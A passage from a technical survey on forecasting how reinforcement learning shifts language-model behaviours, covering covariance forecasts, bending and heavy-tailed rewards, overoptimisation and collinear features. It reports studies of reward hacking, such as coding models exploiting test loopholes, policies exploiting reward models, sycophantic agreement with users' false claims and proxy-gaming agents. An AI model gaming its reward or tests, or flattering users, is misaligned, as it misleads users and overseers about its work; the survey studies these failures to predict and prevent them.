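Here t counts training batches, and κη is a constant that sets how strongly the recipe changes the policy in response to advantages. The sign of g determines whether the behaviour becomes more or less common, and if g is near zero, the behaviour stays at its starting prevalence. The product g·p(1 − p) is the covariance of the behaviour with the standardised reward. The rule therefore uses the same quantity as the first-order forecast, but applies it to the log odds and updates p during the run.

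Reflection's rule differs from the ideal tilt in how it treats rare behaviours. If g stays fixed, the rule needs about seven times as many batches to bring a behaviour from 1% to 10% as from 10% to 50%, because an output can change the policy only when it is sampled. The tilt needs nearly the same increase in λ for both.

Reflection measured p and g before training, from a few dozen scored groups. It fitted κη on one completed run and reused the value for other runs. This is closer to a real forecast than a method that needs the outcome of the run it predicts, though a developer must first have finished one comparable run.

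The same reasoning predicts that reward rises at a rate of κη times its standard deviation within groups, and that the rise slows as the outputs become equally good. Across 318 training runs, the predicted and actual gains in the components of the reward had a correlation of 0.79. For comparison, the correlation was 0.46 for the pass@k ceiling alone, which is roughly what the starting checkpoint could score if someone always kept the best of k attempts.

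The 0.79 figure measures how well the method predicted gains in reward, and it would be just as high if every prediction were doubled. For behaviours, Reflection mainly reports the direction of change. With the same κη, the rule predicted whether a misbehaviour would grow or shrink under different reward functions. The company used such predictions to choose filters and reward changes to reduce unnecessary markdown and template-heavy answers. These are a developer's reports about its own training runs, many of which presumably shared data and code, so the 318 runs provide less evidence than 318 independent tests would.

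Another observation from Reflection suggests that starting measurements can miss something. Reflection rewrote the reasoning in its example conversations to be more concise, which left the checkpoint's initial conversation rating unchanged. But the new checkpoint improved much faster under the same reinforcement learning recipe. The initial rating would not have predicted this difference, though the rule might have, since it uses the spread of rewards rather than their average.

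Whether a run learns a very rare behaviour depends more on chance than on any smooth curve. Sanchez-Corcuera, Zulaika and colleagues (2026), in *RL Can Only Reinforce What It Sees Succeed*, trained small language models on puzzles where the right action was sometimes rare. Each run learned the action everywhere or not at all. The expected number of groups in which the action wins predicted which runs would learn it, and about 35 such groups gave even odds. An action that succeeds once in a thousand attempts wins in about 1.6% of groups of 16, so a run would need some 2,200 groups to have an even chance of learning it. The models had at most 85 million parameters, and the threshold shifted with the learning rate and model size, so the figure of 35 shouldn't be assumed to hold for a large chatbot. Reflection had the same problem in mind when it wanted Beam to admit ignorance. Beam's starting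 policy rarely did so, so Reflection added examples before reinforcement learning began.

The training recipe can matter as much as how often the starting policy cheats. *SimHack* (Deng, Bie and Ponomareva, 2026) studied coding models that could earn reward by exploiting loopholes in the tests. Across 325 runs, the team recorded when exploits first made up at least half of a run's outputs. Some policies that cheated more often at the start took longer to reach that point, and the same starting policy could reach it at very different times if the team changed the learning rate, the number of attempts per problem or the order of the problems.

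Deng and colleagues predicted the timing with a simulator that also learns how success on one problem changes behaviour on others. They fitted it to ten runs of a 0.6-billion-parameter model and applied it to eight unseen recipes for a 4-billion-parameter model. Its predictions of the median step at which exploits reached half of the outputs were off by 11.3% on average, compared with 23.5% for estimates from five real runs of the target recipe. Timing is therefore predictable to a useful degree, but the simulator needed full records of earlier runs in the same environment, whereas a reward–feature regression uses only the starting policy's outputs.

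### What the successes have in common

In nearly all the successful forecasts, the behaviour had been named in advance and the starting policy already showed it fairly often. Optimisation was mostly moderate, and the forecasts predicted the direction of change better than its size. When the predicted size was accurate, the forecaster had usually taken the scale from finished runs. These tests don't show what happens under much stronger optimisation, when a few very high scores can dominate, and they can't reveal a behaviour that nobody thought to measure.

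These results also support forecasting from covariances and average reward gaps, not from individual coefficients. None of these teams predicted a behaviour's drift from its coefficient in a regression that held other features fixed. So the 20 correct signs of Wang and colleagues and the nine correct predictions about robots don't support reading a positive coefficient for confidence as a forecast of more confident answers.

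## When the reward bends or rare outputs score very high

In most of those comparisons, the policy stayed fairly close to the answers the forecaster had sampled. Harder optimisation moves the policy to answers that were rare in the sample and had little influence on the fitted slope.

Suppose that length has a Gaussian distribution among the answers to a prompt and that the reward depends on length alone. The fitted slope then equals the average steepness of the reward curve, with each length weighted by how often the base policy produces it (Stein's lemma). Only 2.3% of the answers are more than two standard deviations longer than average. If the reward rose by 1 per standard deviation up to that point and fell by 5 per standard deviation beyond it, the fitted slope would be 0.86, not much less than the slope of 1 for a reward that rises forever. At λ = 3, the drift forecast from this slope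 is 2.6 standard deviations. The exact drift is about 1.5, because the tilt gives little weight to lengths at which the reward falls steeply. Collecting more answers would make the estimate of 0.86 more precise but would not correct the forecast.

### A reward that levels off

The covariance between a feature and the reward changes as the policy moves. Differentiating the rate of drift that Shapira and colleagues derived shows how fast it changes at the start, which adds a second-order term to the forecast:

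drift of f ≈ λ · Cov₀(f, r) + (λ²/2) · κ₀(f, r, r)

Here κ₀(f, r, r) is the joint third cumulant of the feature and the reward, with the reward counted twice. It equals the average of (f − E₀[f]) · (r − E₀[r])² under the base policy, which is the covariance between the feature and the squared distance of the reward from its average. It is positive if answers with a lot of the feature tend to have rewards far from the average, in either direction, and negative if answers with little of the feature do.

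Suppose a reward levels off as answers get longer. Let length L be standard normal among the answers to a prompt, and let r = L − 0.25L². Extra length raises this reward until L = 2 and lowers it afterwards. A straight-line fit has a slope of exactly 1 and an R² of 0.89. Few developers would suspect a problem, since the best fit in the regressions of Eshuijs and colleagues has an R² of 0.70.

The tilt multiplies the Gaussian density of L by exp(λL − 0.25λL²). Completing the square gives another Gaussian, with mean λ/(1 + 0.5λ) and variance 1/(1 + 0.5λ). The third cumulant is −1, because short answers score far below the average while long ones stay fairly close to it. The forecasts compare with the exact drift as follows, in standard deviations of length:

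| λ | Exact drift | First-order forecast | With the second-order term |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.40 | 0.50 | 0.38 |
| 1 | 0.67 | 1.00 | 0.50 |
| 2 | 1.00 | 2.00 | 0.00 |
| 4 | 1.33 | 4.00 | −4.00 |

At λ = 4, the first-order forecast is three times too high. Adding the second-order term makes it worse, because the forecast is then that answers will get much shorter, when they actually get longer. The exact drift can be written as the series λ − λ²/2 + λ³/4 − …, in which each term is −λ/2 times the one before. Each added term therefore improves the forecast when λ is below 2 and worsens it when λ is above 2. This makes the second-order term more useful as a warning than as a correction. If it is as large as the first-order term at the planned λ, the developer shouldn't trust either term.

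The growth in length slows because of falls in both the variance of length and the average steepness of the reward at the lengths the policy produces. By λ = 4, each has dropped to a third of its initial value, so the covariance, which is their product in this example, has dropped to a ninth.

A bend can also make forecasts of relative size wrong, though these are otherwise safer than forecasts of absolute size. Suppose the reward also contains 0.5C, where confidence C is standard normal and independent of length. The first-order forecast is that length moves twice as far as confidence at every λ. In fact, they move equally far at λ = 2, and at λ = 4 confidence has risen by 2 standard deviations and length by only 1.33. Confidence moves further despite its smaller coefficient because its part of the reward never levels off.

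### Bends in real rewards

There is direct evidence that the relationship between reward and answer length bends. In *Bias Fitting to Mitigate Length Bias of Reward Model in RLHF*, Zhao, Cai and colleagues (2025) trained reward models from two open language models with 7 and 9 billion parameters, using part of Anthropic's hh-rlhf data. They then trained a small network to predict the score from only the number of tokens in an answer. The fitted curve rises almost in a straight line up to about 100 tokens, then becomes noticeably flatter and in some cases declines slightly.

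The team fitted the curve to pooled answers from many prompts, so part of the bend may reflect differences between prompts. For example, questions that call for long answers may tend to get lower scores.

Even so, the optimised policies ended up beyond the bend. On a separate set of prompts, the answers that best-of-8 selected with the ordinary 7-billion-parameter reward model averaged 148 tokens. The team also used the same reward model to pick the better answer in each pair of answers, then trained a policy on those pairs with direct preference optimisation. This policy's answers averaged 254 tokens. A slope fitted mainly to answers of under 100 tokens would have been wrong for both results.

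Human ratings can shift in a similar way. While training Beam, Reflection collected new ratings every two weeks on answers from Beam's latest checkpoints. Raters compared each answer with a reference answer and marked it on nine attributes, including "coverage" (whether it deals with all parts of the request in enough depth) and "focus" (whether it avoids tangents, filler and repetition). Coverage had the largest weight in ratings of the early, weaker checkpoints, but its weight decreased in ratings of later checkpoints, while the weight of focus increased.

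Diminishing returns would explain this. Once most answers cover the whole request, covering more adds little, and the extra material may start to look like filler. The levelling reward also has diminishing returns. A developer who refitted the regression on answers from the policy at λ = 4 would find a slope of 0.33 for length instead of 1.

Reflection doesn't establish the cause, however. Later answers may have differed less in coverage, in which case coverage would account for less of the variation in ratings even if the raters valued it as much as before. The reference answers may also have changed. Whatever the cause, weights the company had estimated on an early checkpoint would have been out of date for a later one, so it recalibrated its automatic judges.

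### When a few high scores reverse the forecast

Even if the reward depends linearly on every feature, a forecast can get the direction wrong just because one kind of answer has more variable scores than another.

Suppose 20% of the base policy's answers to a prompt agree with the user's false claim. Their rewards are normally distributed with mean −0.5 and standard deviation 1.5. The other answers' rewards have mean 0 and standard deviation 1. Regressing reward on agreement gives a coefficient of −0.5, and the covariance between them is 0.2 × 0.8 × (−0.5) = −0.08. The first-order forecast is therefore a fall in agreement of 8 percentage points per unit of λ.

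For the exact result, recall that the tilt multiplies the odds of agreement by the ratio of the two groups' averages of exp(λr). For a normal distribution with mean m and standard deviation s, this average is exp(λm + λ²s²/2). The log odds of agreement therefore change by

−0.5λ + 0.625λ²

The difference in means gives the negative term, and the difference in variances gives the positive one. Agreement develops as follows:

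| λ | Exact share agreeing | First-order forecast | With the second-order term |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 18.4% | 16.8% | 18.6% |
| 0.8 | 20.0% | 13.6% | 20.8% |
| 2 | 52.8% | 4.0% | 48.8% |
| 3 | 93.9% | −4.0% | 96.8% |

Agreement falls at first, as forecast, and is lowest at λ = 0.4. It then rises, gets back to its starting level at λ = 0.8, and passes one half just before λ = 2. Here the second-order term is a great help, in contrast to the example of the levelling reward, because the difference in spread is exactly what it measures. (By λ = 4, though, it predicts that 167% of answers will agree.)

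The reversal comes from a few high-scoring answers. About three in a thousand answers score above 3, and nearly two thirds of those agree with the user. At λ = 2, the tilt makes an answer that scores 3 about 400 times as likely as before, relative to one that scores 0.

Agreement also falls and then rises under best-of-n. It drops to 16.5% with n = 2, returns to about 20% with n = 8, and reaches roughly a quarter with n = 16 and more than a third with n = 64. A developer who checked the forecast only with n = 2 or n = 4 would conclude that it was right.

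Shapira and colleagues describe the reverse case in an appendix. Every agreeing answer scores 1. Correcting answers usually score 0, but a small share η of them score R, where R > 1. If ηR < 1, agreeing answers have the higher average score and weak optimisation increases agreement, but strong optimisation always favours the rare corrections that score R.

With η = 1% and R = 10, for example, the average scores are 1 for agreement and 0.1 for correction, but agreement still drops below its starting level once λ exceeds about 0.39. If half of the base policy's answers agreed, only 1.2% would do so at λ = 1. This reversal is welcome, but it would be just as hard to forecast. A sample of 64 correcting answers, the number the team drew per prompt in its experiments, would contain none of the excellent ones more than half the time.

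They also plot the scores of 128 answers to each of three randomly chosen prompts, and the distributions are skewed to different degrees. Unequal tails therefore occur with a real reward model, although three prompts are too few to estimate how often such tails reverse a forecast.

### Errors with heavy tails

A normal distribution has thin tails, so the average of exp(λr) is finite for every λ. In *Catastrophic Goodhart*, Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) study what happens when this average is infinite. They write the reward as utility (what the developer wants) plus error. They call a distribution heavy-tailed if the probability of exceeding x shrinks more slowly than e^(−tx) for every t above zero.

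They prove that if the reward has a heavy tail under the base policy, some policies combine an arbitrarily high average reward with an arbitrarily small KL divergence from the base policy. If the heavy tail comes from error and utility has a light tail, the utility of such policies approaches a level no higher than that of the base policy. They call this outcome catastrophic Goodhart, after Goodhart's law, which holds that a measure stops being a good one when it becomes a target.

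The proof relies on outputs that are very rare and score extremely high. Choose a large threshold t, raise the probability of a reward above t to 10/t, and leave everything else in proportion. The average reward goes up by at least 10. The cost in KL divergence depends on how rare such rewards were to begin with:

| Threshold t | Share of outputs above t afterwards | KL if the base probability was 1/t³ (heavy tail) | KL if it was e^(−t) (light tail) |
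|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 1% | 0.15 nats | 9.9 nats |
| 1,000,000 | 0.001% | 0.0003 nats | 10.0 nats |

In the bottom row, the heavy-tailed outputs have become ten trillion times more common. The logarithm of that increase is only about 30, and the KL average includes it for just one output in 100,000, so the penalty is tiny. The other 99,999 outputs are no better than before. With the light tail, the logarithm grows as fast as the threshold, so the same gain in reward requires a KL divergence of about 10 nats however the policy achieves it.

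If the reward has a heavy upper tail, the ideal policy that the forecast is meant to approximate does not exist, because the factor Z in its formula, the base average of exp(λr), is infinite for every positive λ. This can't strictly happen with a language model, because there are only finitely many texts below a given length. Kwa and colleagues therefore count a reward as heavy-tailed if it takes sufficiently large values and a heavy-tailed distribution describes it well over the range that occurs. With such a reward Z is finite, but a few rare outputs with very high rewards can account for nearly all of it.

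The theorem shows that these bad policies exist, but not that training finds them. Kwa and colleagues think it more likely that reward and KL divergence would both keep growing under an ordinary KL penalty, in which case utility might grow too. They are more worried about training set-ups that hold KL at a fixed target, where a policy can make its exploits more extreme, and so get more reward, by giving up some of the quality of its normal answers.

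By contrast, they also prove that if utility and error are independent and both have light tails, and utility has no upper limit, the ideal policy's utility grows without limit as the KL penalty weakens. Independence is a strong assumption that they say probably fails in practice. For example, agreeing with the user may raise an answer's error and lower its utility.

GRPO's standardisation of rewards, which the theorem doesn't cover, gives some protection against extreme scores. In a group of 16 outputs, no standardised reward can exceed about 3.9, because an extreme score also inflates the standard deviation by which GRPO divides. But when one score is extreme, the other 15 outputs have almost identical advantages, so the policy learns almost nothing from the differences between them. An extreme output can still come to dominate the policy's behaviour after many updates if the policy keeps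 sampling it.

Kwa and colleagues tested two open reward models for heavy-tailed scores, a model from OpenAssistant with 1.4 billion parameters and Starling, with 7 billion. The distribution of the OpenAssistant model's scores for strings of random tokens looked roughly normal, as did that of Starling's scores for 16,000 texts written by a Llama chat model. For Starling's scores on 30,000 random strings, one diagnostic showed possible signs of a heavy tail, but another was consistent with a light one. The team gives more weight to the Llama texts because a chat model is a more realistic starting policy than a generator of random strings.

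They also used an optimisation method to search for strings that Starling scores very highly. The best one they found scored 2.24, compared with an average of 0.33, and Llama would generate it with a probability of about e^(−1340). A policy that produced this string in 1% of its answers would have a KL divergence of 13 nats from Llama but would raise the average reward by only about 0.02.

The evidence so far is against catastrophic Goodhart in these two models, but the search covered a tiny part of the possible strings, and a sample of 16,000 texts is unlikely to contain an output that occurs once in a million. A developer can rule out the problem by bounding the reward, but this has a drawback if large differences matter. Kwa and colleagues give the example of an agent that trades stocks. If its reward has a ceiling, the agent has no reason to prefer an enormous gain to a large one.

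### Overoptimisation curves

Researchers knew that optimisation could improve quality and then reduce it before anyone connected this to the tails of reward models. In the standard demonstration, from 2022, Gao, Schulman and Hilton used one reward model in place of human judgement and called its scores "gold". They optimised policies against other reward models trained to imitate it. The imitation's score kept rising, but the gold score peaked and then fell. For best-of-n, they described the change in the gold score as d(α − βd), where d is the square root of the KL divergence and α and β are constants fitted to the data.

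A gold score is a measurable property of an output, so the same mathematics applies to it as to any other feature. Under the ideal tilt, the average gold score peaks where its covariance with the training reward reaches zero. The first-order forecast holds that covariance at its starting value, so it predicts that the gold score will keep rising however far optimisation goes.

Reversing the example of the levelling reward produces such a peak. Let the training reward be L and the gold score be L − 0.25L². The tilted policy then has an average length of λ, at a KL divergence of λ²/2. The average gold score changes by λ − 0.25λ². This equals d(√2 − 0.5d), where d is the square root of the KL divergence, and has the same form as the formula of Gao and colleagues. The gold score peaks at 2 nats and returns to its starting level at 8 nats, while the forecast of length remains exact throughout.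 A regression may therefore predict every listed feature correctly even though the developer is wrong about whether more of that feature is good.

Manheim and Garrabrant, who classified the ways Goodhart's law can operate, call this the extremal form, in which a relationship that holds over the ordinary range breaks down at the extreme values that optimisation selects. In the regressional form, the reward is the gold score plus independent noise, so selecting for reward partly selects for noise. If both parts are Gaussian, the gold score rises by a constant fraction of the reward's gain, equal to the gold score's share of the total variance, and never falls as the reward increases. A gold score that peaks and then declines therefore needs another explanation, such as a bend in the reward or an unequal tail.

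In *Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation*, Wen, Lou and colleagues (2024) tested whether accuracy, a standard measure of reward model quality, predicts such a decline. Accuracy is how often a reward model picks the better of two answers. They trained ten reward models from the same language model and corrupted a different share of the preference labels for each. Each model in turn served as the gold standard, with the other nine as proxies. The team then compared how much the gold score rose when they optimised against a proxy with how much it rose when they optimised against the gold standard directly.

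More accurate proxies generally did better, with rank correlations of 0.75 for best-of-n and 0.61 for PPO. Proxies of similar accuracy could still lead to quite different results. Under stronger best-of-n selection, the gold score hardly declined when one reward model was the gold standard, but eventually declined for nearly every proxy when the gold standard was a model trained on data with 15% of the labels flipped. If proxy and gold scores had differed only by Gaussian noise, accuracy would have determined the amount of overoptimisation, but the best-of-n results included clear exceptions. The gold standards were reward models, so the experiment doesn't measure what people would have thought of the answers.

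The choice of answers in the accuracy test also mattered. For PPO, accuracy was most informative when the better answer in each pair ranked near the top and the worse one in the middle. For best-of-n, pairs of middling and poor answers worked better. Wen and colleagues attribute this to PPO optimising more aggressively, so that its outcome depends more on how the proxy ranks very good answers. The same reasoning applies to the R² of a reward–feature regression, which also averages over ordinary answers and may be high even if the regression fits the best ones poorly.

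Overoptimisation remains a practical problem. Reflection trained Beam with three successive versions of its recipe, tracking conversational quality with an automatic judge calibrated to human preferences. In the first version, the rating peaked early and then collapsed as the policy exploited its reward model. The second used stronger judges and better reference answers, and the rating levelled off early. After the company had fixed the exploits, the rating rose throughout the third, and human raters then preferred Beam to a competing model 56.3% of the time, close to the judge's forecast of 56.5%. The rating improved at first under all three recipes, so Reflection could not have predicted from the direction of the early change which one would collapse.

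## When features that moved together in the sample separate

A forecast can fail even if the reward is linear in every feature and no output scores extremely high. When two features usually occur together in a sample of ordinary answers, a regression often can't identify which one the reward responds to. This causes little error in the forecast while the policy keeps producing them together, but a large error if the policy learns during training to produce one without the other.

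### What the sample can't tell apart

Suppose the developer counts the words and the distinct factual claims in each of 100 answers, standardises both counts within prompts, and finds a correlation ρ of 0.95. Statisticians call such features collinear. Nearly every answer that is long for its prompt also makes many claims, so few answers show how the reward changes when only one of the two counts changes.

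The regression can still estimate the sum of the two coefficients, which is the change in reward when words and claims both rise by one standard deviation. It estimates their difference badly, because the difference depends on the few answers in which the two counts disagree. With n answers and a residual standard deviation of s, the standard errors are

SE(b₁ + b₂) = s · √(2 / (n(1 + ρ)))

SE(b₁ − b₂) = s · √(2 / (n(1 − ρ)))

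With n = 100 and s = 1, the standard error is 0.10 for the sum of the coefficients and 0.63 for their difference. Each coefficient on its own has a standard error of 0.32, compared with 0.10 if the features were uncorrelated.

Suppose the fit gives coefficients of 0.5 for words and 0.5 for claims. The reward may respond only to claims, with true coefficients of (0, 1), or only to words, with (1, 0). Both possibilities lie 1.6 standard errors from the fit, so the data don't rule out either. The developer would need about 4,000 answers to reduce the standard error of the difference between the coefficients to 0.10.

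A regression can fit well with the wrong coefficients. If the true coefficients are (0, 1), they explain 50% of the variance in reward, while the wrong ones, (0.5, 0.5), explain 48.8%. The developer would need about 650 fresh answers before that gap reached two standard errors. A higher R² means less residual noise, which shrinks the standard errors of both the sum and the difference of the coefficients, but the difference's standard error stays six times as large as the sum's. Held-out answers also come from the same base policy, so they mostly test the regression on answers in which words and claims agree.

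Ridge and lasso regression give more stable estimates but add no information about how the effect splits between the two features. Ridge penalises the sum of squared coefficients, which pulls the two coefficients towards each other. If least squares gives (0, 1), adding 0.1 × (b₁² + b₂²) to the average squared error changes the estimates to (0.31, 0.64). Lasso penalises absolute values and tends to drop one of the two features. If the true coefficients are (0.5, 0.5) but noise has produced least-squares estimates of (0.9, 0.1), lasso subtracts the same amount from each while both are positive, so a moderate penalty leaves (0.8, 0). A developer who reads the zero as evidence that claims don't matter would be wrong, because noise determined which coefficient lasso dropped.

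Reward models face the same difficulty when they learn from human choices. In *Selective Tie Learning*, Moya, Matlia and colleagues (2026) describe how a feature that people don't care about can inherit predictive power from a correlated one that they do care about, even with unlimited data from the same source. They add pairs of equally good answers that differ only in the unwanted feature. The same problem arose in a robot experiment in *Environment Edits as a Corrective Signal for Reward Learning* (2026), where people's corrections of the arm never showed whether they cared about a laptop or the cup near it. After someone moved the laptop away, one of the models could learn that they cared about the laptop.

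### When the split starts to matter

If training only reweights the base policy's answers, the developer can get the split between the features wrong and still forecast well, because the first-order forecast is λΣb and the off-diagonal entries of Σ are 0.95. The middle column below gives the drifts for this case. The last column is for a policy that can raise each feature without affecting the other, and can raise both equally easily. All drifts are in standard deviations per unit of λ, with the drift in words listed first.

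| Coefficients (words, claims) | Drift if training reweights answers | Drift if the features move independently |
|---|---|---|
| Fitted: (0.5, 0.5) | 0.975, 0.975 | 0.5, 0.5 |
| Reward responds only to claims: (0, 1) | 0.95, 1 | 0, 1 |
| Reward responds only to words: (1, 0) | 1, 0.95 | 1, 0 |

Under reweighting, all three rows predict longer answers with more claims, and the errors are at most 2.5% of λ. Each feature's forecast has a standard error of about 0.10λ, although each coefficient's standard error is 0.32. If the features move independently, the fit predicts a moderate rise in both, but the policy would learn either to make more claims in the same number of words or to pad its answers without adding claims.

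A KL penalty discourages this kind of separation. In the Gaussian case, raising average claims by one standard deviation while holding average words fixed produces a KL divergence of 5.1 nats, because the base policy rarely writes such dense answers. The tilt raises claims by the same amount with a divergence of 0.5 nats by letting words rise too. This may partly explain why forecasts have done well for policies that stayed close to their starting point. The policy may still separate the features if the penalty is weak or the training algorithm doesn't take the route with the smallest divergence.

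### Drift under gradient training

Gradient training changes parameters, and each parameter affects many answers at once. Write F_j for the policy's average of feature j and J for its average reward, both as functions of the parameters. The gradient ∇J lists how fast J changes with each parameter. A small training step of size η moves the parameters by η∇J, so the feature changes by

change in F_j ≈ η ∇F_j · ∇J

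The dot denotes the inner product, which is the sum over all parameters of the product of the two gradients' entries. A feature rises if the parameter changes that raise the reward also, on balance, raise the feature. If the reward is exactly linear in the listed features, the drifts are ηKb, where K_jk = ∇F_j · ∇F_k. The matrix K replaces the covariance matrix Σ.

The two can be compared exactly for a single prompt when the policy has one adjustable score (a logit) for each possible answer. The covariance adds up

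π(y) · (f(y) − F) · (r(y) − J)

over all answers y. The inner product adds up the same terms with π(y)² in place of π(y). If all answers are equally likely, the two are proportional. Otherwise, plain gradient training gives common answers extra influence. A variant called the natural gradient, which rescales each step by how strongly the parameters affect the output distribution, recovers the covariance exactly in this set-up.

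A language model has no separate logit for each complete answer, so K can differ from Σ in any of its entries. Suppose the gradients for words and claims have equal length and the cosine of the angle between them is q. If the reward responds only to claims, the word count will change by q times as much as the claim count. With q = 0.95 the result matches the reweighting column of the table, and with q = 0 it matches the independent column. With a negative q, answers get shorter as claims increase, although the two counts rose together in the sample. Luo and colleagues' cube-stacking robots showed the effect across prompts, because a position preference learned from one decoy colour carried over to the other.

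The regression's residual is uncorrelated with the listed features in the sample, but its gradient need not be perpendicular to theirs. When optimisation increases an unlisted property that raises the reward, it can therefore change a listed feature too.

Experiments suggest that the difference between K and Σ can be large. In *A Long Way to Go*, Singhal, Xu and colleagues (2023) trained 7-billion-parameter Llama models with PPO and asked how much of the gain in reward came from longer answers. They grouped answers by length, in 20-token bins, and compared the reward before and after training within each bin. Any gain at the same length must have come from something other than length.

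The reported figures also allow a rough comparison with reweighting. Under a Gaussian tilt, the share of the reward gain that doesn't come from length equals the share of reward variance unexplained by length, which is one minus the squared correlation between length and reward.

| Data | Correlation of reward with length | Non-length share under reweighting | Non-length share observed |
|---|---|---|---|
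| WebGPT (questions answered with web sources) | 0.72 | 48% | 2% |
| RLCD (dialogues with synthetic preferences) | 0.67 | 55% | 27% |
| Stack (technical questions) | 0.55 | 70% | 53% |

In all three cases, training got more of its reward from length than reweighting would have, probably because a network learns to write longer answers far more easily than better answers of the same length. The comparison is only approximate, because the correlations don't isolate answers to the same prompt, and on WebGPT and Stack the answers before and after training overlapped little in length. Singhal and colleagues therefore repeated the runs with a KL penalty three times as strong, and the share of the reward gain on WebGPT that didn't come from length was still only 15%.

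They also changed answer length in two ways. In the first, which was pure selection, they sampled eight answers from the starting model and kept the longest. In the second, they trained the model using PPO with a reward that depended only on length and peaked at a target. On WebGPT, the longest of eight averaged 141 tokens and beat the starting model's answers 48% of the time, according to simulated human judges. The PPO-trained model's answers averaged 118 tokens and won 56% of the time. On RLCD, the win rates were 52% and 64%, and the trained model's answers were again shorter.

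So training on length also produced something the judges liked, which selecting for length did not. Singhal and colleagues suspect the KL penalty was responsible, as it may have ruled out repetitive padding. Without the penalty, the PPO win rates fell to 53% and 51%. However, the two methods didn't optimise quite the same thing, since the longest of eight outputs may be a rambling outlier that the target length used in training would have discouraged.

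### Cheaper routes to one of the features

A correlation often breaks because the policy finds an easy method, rarely used by the base policy, for producing one feature. *Correlated Proxies* (Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan, 2024) bases its definition of reward hacking on this breakdown. A reward is a correlated proxy if it correlates positively with the true reward over the situations and actions of a base policy. Hacking occurs when a policy optimised for the proxy achieves less true reward than the base policy did.

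In one of their simulations, a few autonomous cars share a motorway with human drivers. The proxy is average speed and the true reward is minus the total commute time. Under ordinary driving, higher speeds go with shorter commutes. The optimised cars block the on-ramps, so traffic on the motorway flows freely and the cars on the ramps never arrive. Human drivers hardly ever stop on a ramp indefinitely, so no reasonable sample of their driving would have shown average speed rising while commutes got longer.

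The same happened in all five environments the team tested. In the language-model case, a large reward model stood in for the true reward and a smaller one was the proxy. The average true reward was 16.4 under the base policy and 9.2 after optimisation without a penalty. With the best setting of a KL penalty it was 16.8, but the team chose that setting using the true reward, which a developer usually can't do.

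Laidlaw and colleagues also prove how much a correlation guarantees. With both gains in standard deviations under the base policy and a correlation of r,

true gain ≥ (1/r) · (proxy gain − √((1 − r²) · χ²))

Here χ² measures distance from the base policy and grows much faster than KL when a rare output becomes common. For r = 0.95 and a Gaussian proxy whose mean shifts upwards, the gain the theorem guarantees reaches zero when the proxy has risen by about 1.9 standard deviations, at a KL divergence of 1.8 nats. If the rewards are jointly Gaussian, the tilt keeps raising the true reward well past that point, but a correlation of 0.95 alone doesn't guarantee that it will.

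For policies that act over many steps, a measure of distance from the base policy has to cover the situations they reach as well as the actions they choose. In a simulation of diabetes treatment, a policy that usually gave slightly less insulin than the base policy stayed close to it at each step, yet the patients' glucose levels ended up far outside the healthy range. Small changes to each action could likewise break a correlation that a developer found in samples of an agent's behaviour.

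In robotics, Tien, He and colleagues (2022), in *Causal Confusion and Reward Misidentification in Preference-Based Reward Learning*, trained reward models on 52,326 comparisons between attempts at three simulated tasks. They then optimised one policy against the learned reward and another against the true one:

| Task | Learned reward's accuracy on held-out comparisons | Success with learned reward | Success with true reward |
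|---|---|---|---|
| Reach a target | 96.6% | 10% | 83% |
| Feed a patient | 97.6% | 60% | 99% |
| Scratch an itch | 92.8% | 1% | 97% |

The learned rewards gave higher scores to the failing policies than to the successful ones, so poor optimisation doesn't explain the failures. In the feeding task, nearly all recorded attempts brought the spoon towards the mouth from the front. Along that path, the distance to the mouth and the signed difference in position shrink together. The reward model used the signed difference, which keeps falling after the spoon passes the mouth, and the optimised robot moved the spoon towards the back of the patient's head.

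In the reaching task, fast joint rotation went with slightly higher reward in the data, and the reward model gave it a small positive weight. By folding its arm and spinning, the robot reached rotation speeds far beyond those in the sample, where even a small weight produced a large reward. Held-out accuracy did not predict such failures. In one set of runs, reward models with 99.5% validation accuracy led to worse behaviour than others with 98.5%.

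### Caps, penalties and new prompts

The developer can also break a correlation by limiting or penalising one of the features. Suppose a hard limit stops answers from getting longer. Among answers of equal length, the number of claims has only about a tenth of its usual variance (1 − 0.95² = 0.0975). Under reweighting, claims would then rise by 0.0975λ if the reward depends only on claims, and not at all if it depends only on words. The fitted coefficients of (0.5, 0.5) predict a rise of 0.049λ, which is wrong in both cases. A penalty on words has a similar but milder effect, because it makes the reward depend on claims and words in different directions.

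In Singhal and colleagues' experiments, the Stack answers came close to such a limit. They averaged 203 tokens before training and 257 after, while the average on WebGPT rose from 100 to 230. The team thinks this is probably why more than half of the reward gain on Stack came from properties other than length, though those properties may also earn more reward on technical questions.

New prompts can break a correlation without any change to the policy or the reward. *Exploring and Addressing Reward Confusion in Offline Preference Learning* (2024) recounts a well-known case from the video game CoinRun. During training, the coin was always at the right-hand end of the level, so an agent could confuse running to the right with getting the coin.

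There is a milder example in measurements by Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Bias Substitution*. They drew 64 answers to each prompt from a small Llama model, scored them with five reward models, and computed the correlation between score and length within each prompt. The averages were as follows:

| Reward model | General instructions (AlpacaEval) | School maths (GSM8K) |
|---|---|---|
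| OpenAssistant DeBERTa | 0.17 | 0.30 |
| Allen Institute, 8 billion parameters | −0.06 | 0.03 |
| Skywork on Llama, 8 billion | 0.13 | 0.02 |
| Skywork on Qwen, 8 billion | 0.07 | −0.01 |
| Skywork on Qwen, 0.6 billion | 0.09 | −0.02 |

Three of the five correlations change sign, although several of the maths values are close to zero. Either length correlates with different properties in maths answers, or the reward models treat it differently there. Either way, a forecast fitted on general instructions would poorly predict how training on maths changes length.

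The table also suggests that length matters less to recent reward models than it did in 2023. In a GRPO run without a length penalty, Lamparth and colleagues found that answers grew only from 192 to 204 tokens, though a 256-token limit during training left little room for growth. Length is still a problem, however. Lamparth and colleagues cite Mahmoud and colleagues (2026), who scored answers against rubrics made up mostly of criteria for whether some item was present. Among answers to the same prompt, those that met more of the criteria tended to be longer, and answers grew during training.

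The same survey describes a study by Park and colleagues (2024) of the reward implied by a policy trained with direct preference optimisation. That reward had little correlation with length on the preference data, but a substantial one on answers that the trained policy wrote. A developer who had checked only the preference data would have seen no reason to worry about length.

### Length and endorsement in 14,375 answers

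Lamparth and colleagues also measured how answer length relates to flattery. They used existing answers from eight language models to posts on a Reddit forum where people ask whether they behaved badly in a personal conflict, and kept only the posts where Reddit users had found the poster to be at fault. Of the remaining 14,375 answers, a language-model judge had labelled 39% as endorsing what the poster did. The endorsing answers were 124.5 characters shorter on average (95% interval 108.9 to 140.0) after adjustment for the model and the post. Without the adjustment for the post, they were only 73.3 characters shorter.

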